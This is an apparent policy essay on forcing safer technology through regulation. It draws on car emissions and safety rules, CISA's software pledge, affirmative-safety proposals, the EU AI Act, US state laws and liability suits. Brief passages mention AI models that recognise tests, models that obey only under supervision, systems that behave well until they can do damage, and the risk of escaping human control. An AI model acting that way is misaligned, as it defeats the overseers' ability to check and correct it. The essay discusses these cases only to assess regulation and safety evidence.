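In 1970 Congress took the other approach with the Clean Air Act, which ordered cuts of 90 per cent in three pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade and left the method to the companies. This is called technology-forcing, which the National Research Council defines as setting a limit and a deadline that companies can meet only with technology that has worked in experiments or pilot projects but is not yet in wide commercial use. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, warned that the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

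Carmakers first adjusted their existing engines, which made many cars harder to drive and less fuel-efficient. Adjustments alone couldn't meet the emissions limits, so most companies turned to the catalytic converter, which turns pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. No 1974 model had one, but about five in six new cars did a year later. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter, which was allowed because the law limited emissions without requiring a particular device.

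The companies also won several delays. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report that the full cuts took effect only in 1980 and 1981, and that Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. If 0.4 grams was a 90 per cent cut, 1.0 grams was a cut of about 75 per cent. Even so, the law changed cars permanently. An environmental law professor wrote in Live Science in 2026 that today's cars are 99 per cent cleaner than those of 1970, and attributed most of the improvement to the converter.

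### Seat belts and airbags

For cars, by contrast, a 1966 law let the US federal government set safety standards, and the first took effect in 1968. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* estimates that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, with the yearly figure rising from 816 in 1968 to 27,621 in 2012. The estimate includes equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily, so the law accounts for only some of the lives saved.

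Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved in 2012, but they protect only people who fasten them. The number of lives saved rose most when states began to require drivers to buckle up, more than doubling between 1984 and 1988. The government therefore had to regulate drivers as well as cars. A steering column that absorbs the force of a crash works whatever the driver does, so the government doesn't have to regulate drivers to make it effective.

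Regulators also tried technology-forcing with airbags. A 1970 rule required automatic protection for front-seat passengers by July 1973, but the regulator postponed it and accepted alternatives, including a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then stopped offering them. Airbags did not return as standard equipment until Chrysler fitted them in 1988.

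Lee and colleagues offer one explanation for the difference, taken from the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave. Carmakers needed an act of Congress to postpone the emission limits, but the safety regulator could postpone its own rule, so fighting the safety rule was more likely to succeed. Another study concludes that airbags returned because customers had become willing to pay for safety. Lee and colleagues think this underrates the law. They counted patents from 1968 to 1998 and found that airbag inventions increased with the cost of required safety equipment. But their measure showed no significant link for emission controls, where the law plainly changed what companies sold. They attribute this to the 1980s, when emission limits barely changed. That may be right, but it means the patents are weaker evidence than the history of the cars themselves.

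Customer demand could eventually drive the market for airbags because an airbag protects the person who buys the car. Exhaust harms everyone, so a buyer has little reason to pay extra to reduce it. The worst dangers of AI are more like exhaust, in that they extend well beyond the buyer.

### Could the same method work for AI?

The emission law had several advantages. The technology had worked on a small scale, inspectors could measure grams per mile, and no large carmaker could afford to leave the American market. Regulators also eventually began testing cars that had been on the road for years, and could order a recall if a model failed.

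Some proposals for AI, such as filtering dangerous biology out of training data, have reached the pilot stage. A government could therefore require an open-weight model to do badly on questions about biological weapons even after a stated amount of fine-tuning. Developers could meet this target by filtering, gradient routing or a method nobody has thought of yet.

Sparse networks are still too expensive for such a rule, and Scientist AI is still untested. If governments set a deadline for either, they might have to relax it, as California did with its 1990 rule on zero-emission cars. The state had to scale back the rule when carmakers could not produce such cars at a reasonable price, and the National Academies describe it as overreach. Lee and colleagues judge it more favourably because it encouraged carmakers to develop hybrids. A failed target can still produce useful research, but companies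 that have seen a regulator back down will expect it to do so again.

Measurement is harder still. Misalignment has no unit like the grams per mile used for car emissions, and a rule that punished deception during tests might produce models that are better at recognising tests. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though regulators had an exact number to check. For now, technology-forcing rules work better for particular hazards, such as knowledge of pathogens, than for the general aim of making a system trustworthy.

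### Asking software companies to volunteer

Ordinary software has a different problem, because safer ways of building it already exist. Some programming languages, for instance, rule out a class of memory errors that attackers exploit. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a voluntary campaign called Secure by Design to persuade companies to adopt such methods. More than 250 companies signed a pledge with seven goals, such as eliminating default passwords. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the final text was weaker than the agency had wanted, after executives objected to firmer commitments. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* lets each company decide how to meet the goals and demonstrate progress.

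Halfway through the first year of CISA's secure-by-design pledge, Jack Cable, who helped lead the campaign, thought it had "exceeded expectations", according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. By July 2026, the pledge had 367 signatories. A month later, CISA published a review of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which found that 41.5 per cent belonged to types that have ranked among the most serious nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) concludes that voluntary pledges have "underdelivered".

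The figure alone doesn't establish this, since it includes flaws in products from companies that never signed. A fair test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. But the figure does show that well-known methods have not spread fast enough on their own. Rewriting a large program in a safer language can take years, and customers may not notice the difference. The campaign also depended on political support. Its leaders left the government in 2025, after a change of administration, and two of them have since started their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

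If a safer kind of AI became available but cost more, a pledge would probably not be enough to get companies to use it.

### Putting the burden of proof on developers

Wasil and colleagues propose a stronger rule they call affirmative safety. A regulator would name the risks that matter and set a maximum probability for each. A developer would then have to show that its activities stay below those limits, even if nobody had found clear evidence of danger. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where developers must show that a reactor design's expected rate of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

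One illustrative proposal would limit the chance of AI systems escaping human control to 1 in 100,000, and the chance of an economic shock that society has not prepared for to 1 in 1,000. Tests alone could not show that a system meets the stricter limit. To be 95 per cent confident, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and each trial would mean releasing a system and waiting to see whether people lose control of it. Developers would need other grounds for confidence, such as an understanding of how the system works or a proof about how they built it.

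Wasil and colleagues describe one way to examine such grounds. A regulator could give a developer 100 models that all behave well on a set of inputs, but some of which follow instructions only when they detect supervision. The developer would have to identify those models by examining their internal workings. Interpretability tools are not yet reliable enough for this, so a developer that tried it today might well fail.

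The proposal also covers what should happen if researchers find a way to build AI with mathematical guarantees. Wasil and colleagues expect that this method would probably take more time or money than current ones, so governments might have to require developers to use it for all systems above a certain level of capability. Such a requirement would get the safer method adopted, but researchers would still have to find it first.

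Putting the burden of proof on developers might encourage invention, though. A company that cannot sell its next model without strong evidence of safety has a reason to pay for research that could supply it, and would keep more of the value of a safer design than it does now. But it is hard to decide how strict the standard should be. If no developer can meet it, the rule amounts to a ban on new frontier models, and regulators will come under pressure to accept weaker evidence, much as carmakers pressed for delays. Some supporters would welcome a ban until the evidence exists, but people who think the current method is safe enough, or that a less careful country would take the lead, would not.

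### Objections to a threshold

A probability limit means little until somebody says what it applies to. If 1 in 100,000 is the limit for each model, and companies release 50 such models a year, the combined risk over ten years could reach

$$500 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

Regulators would also have to judge estimates of the likelihood of events that have never happened. A nuclear engineer can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

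The level of capability that triggers the rule is no easier to set. Legislators like to base it on the amount of computing used in training, because that is easy to measure. But if training methods became three times as efficient every year (an invented rate), a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take about a ninth of that in two years, and would fall below a fixed threshold while being just as capable. Measuring abilities directly avoids this problem, but it can only happen after training, whereas a rule about how to build a system has to apply before training starts. Regulators would therefore have to predict which projects will reach the triggering level.

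Developers might also move abroad. A government can respond by regulating sales, as the United States does with cars, which must meet American limits wherever they are built. This would work for a chatbot sold to businesses, but it would work badly for an open-weight model that anyone can download. And if the danger is that people lose control of a system, keeping it off the market in one country does not protect the people who live there.

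Strict rules could also help the companies that already dominate. If a convincing safety case costs $50m (again, an invented figure), a company with revenue of $50bn would spend 0.1% of it, but a start-up with $100m would have to spend half its money. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting smaller systems. A demanding rule may also threaten the leaders most, because their staff, software and data suit the method it would restrict. Honda had only a small share of the American market when it met the 1975 emissions limits with its own design. A more serious danger is that one company could own the only design regulators accept, giving it a monopoly. Congress foresaw this in 1970, and the Clean Air Act lets courts order the owner of a patent that others need for compliance to license it.

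### How far existing laws reach into design

No law described here limits powerful systems to safer designs, but Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets nearly the same order of priorities as Kletz. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, but only as far as is "technically feasible", so the rule does not require them to invent safer technology. They must then control the remaining risks and give users the information and training they need.

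Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act requires too much of these systems and that the EU postponed the problem without fixing it.

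General-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, which the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. The code's examples of suitable measures include filtering training data and using techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees. They also include filtering outputs and training a model to refuse certain requests, so a company can follow the code without changing a model's basic design.

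| Law | When it applies | Main demands | Does it reach design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Reduce risks through design, then control the rest | Yes, where technically feasible, but only for high-risk uses |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Since 2025, voluntary | Assess risks, reduce them, report to the AI Office | Optional |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No |
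| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties and a yearly independent audit | No |

The three American state laws mainly require large developers to publish their plans and report what goes wrong. The Illinois law goes furthest. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. An auditor can find that a company has ignored its own plan, but a company can pass without changing how it trains its models if its plan describes what it already does.

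These laws could still help governments write stronger ones. Regulators in the 1970s could set limits because they knew what cars emitted and what had worked in pilot projects. Officials who receive incident reports and audits will be better able to judge what AI developers could achieve if pressed.

### Suing over a defective design

Courts can influence product design without anyone specifying the right design in advance. A person harmed by a badly designed product can sue the manufacturer, and the threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to look for safer designs.

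The EU has extended this principle to software. Its revised product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat AI systems as products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The injured person does not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume the defect if the system is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. But a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It is unclear how this defence would apply to a neural network whose developer knew that it might misbehave but could not have known how.

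In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would also treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. Lawyers have already made similar claims under existing state law. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was defective. The parents of a 16-year-old who also died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design encouraged dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the boy had misused the product.

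After the lawsuits, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, and OpenAI added parental controls. By Kletz's standard these changes are guards, because they limit who uses a model and how, without changing the model itself. Courts may not push companies much further at present. In many American states, anyone who claims a design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative existed, and developers can currently answer that everybody builds chatbots this way. If a competitor demonstrated a safer and affordable way to build one, every company that ignored it would be easier to sue.

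Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Suppose a company is worth $500bn, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50tn of damage. Spending $2bn on a safer design would remove the risk. Society would gain

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \$50\text{tn} = \$50\text{bn},$$

but the company can lose no more than its own value, so the threat of a lawsuit is worth at most $0.5bn to it. It would save money by taking the risk. A severe enough disaster might also leave no working court to sue in.

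Governments could partly remedy this by requiring companies to buy insurance, so that an insurer has to put a price on the danger beforehand, although no insurer could cover $50tn. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes adding punitive damages when a small accident reveals that a much larger one was possible. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money to do so. This works only if dangerous systems tend to cause small accidents first, and a system that behaved well until it could do serious damage would not cause any.

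### Governments as customers

A government can demand more of its suppliers than of companies in general, because a supplier that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Congress began this way with cars, passing a law in 1964 that required vehicles bought by the federal government to meet safety standards. Regulators drew on those standards when they wrote the first rules for all carmakers.

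CISA now encourages software buyers to do the same, by asking which classes of flaw a supplier has eliminated and making security a condition of the contract. *Former CISA officials call for market incentives as next step* (Beard, 2025) reports that Cable and another former official see this kind of pressure as the way to spread safer methods.

A ministry could require machine-checked proofs for the most critical parts of any software that an AI agent writes for it. It could also require that a model for routine office work was never trained on material about weapons. Developers could meet both requirements with existing methods, at least on a modest scale. The ministry's influence would depend on how much it buys and whether it is willing to go without a model that doesn't comply. A ministry that wants the most capable system on the market will be tempted to waive the requirements.

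### Agreements between countries

An international agreement would most directly address the fear that development will move abroad. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that did not join, so a manufacturer gained little by moving to one. Lee and colleagues count the replacements for these chemicals among the successes of technology-forcing, and note that the new aerosol pumps were cheaper than what they replaced.

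A similar agreement on AI would be harder for two reasons. Substitutes for the chemicals were available or close when governments agreed to the phase-out, whereas no demonstrated alternative can yet do what a frontier model does. Inspectors can also test a spray can for a banned chemical, but they cannot tell from a chatbot's answers how its developer trained it. Countries could more easily agree on something that outsiders can check, such as how much computing a training run uses or what evidence a developer must present before it starts. Such a treaty would leave the choice of design open, but developers would no longer have to fear that rivals in other countries could avoid presenting the evidence.
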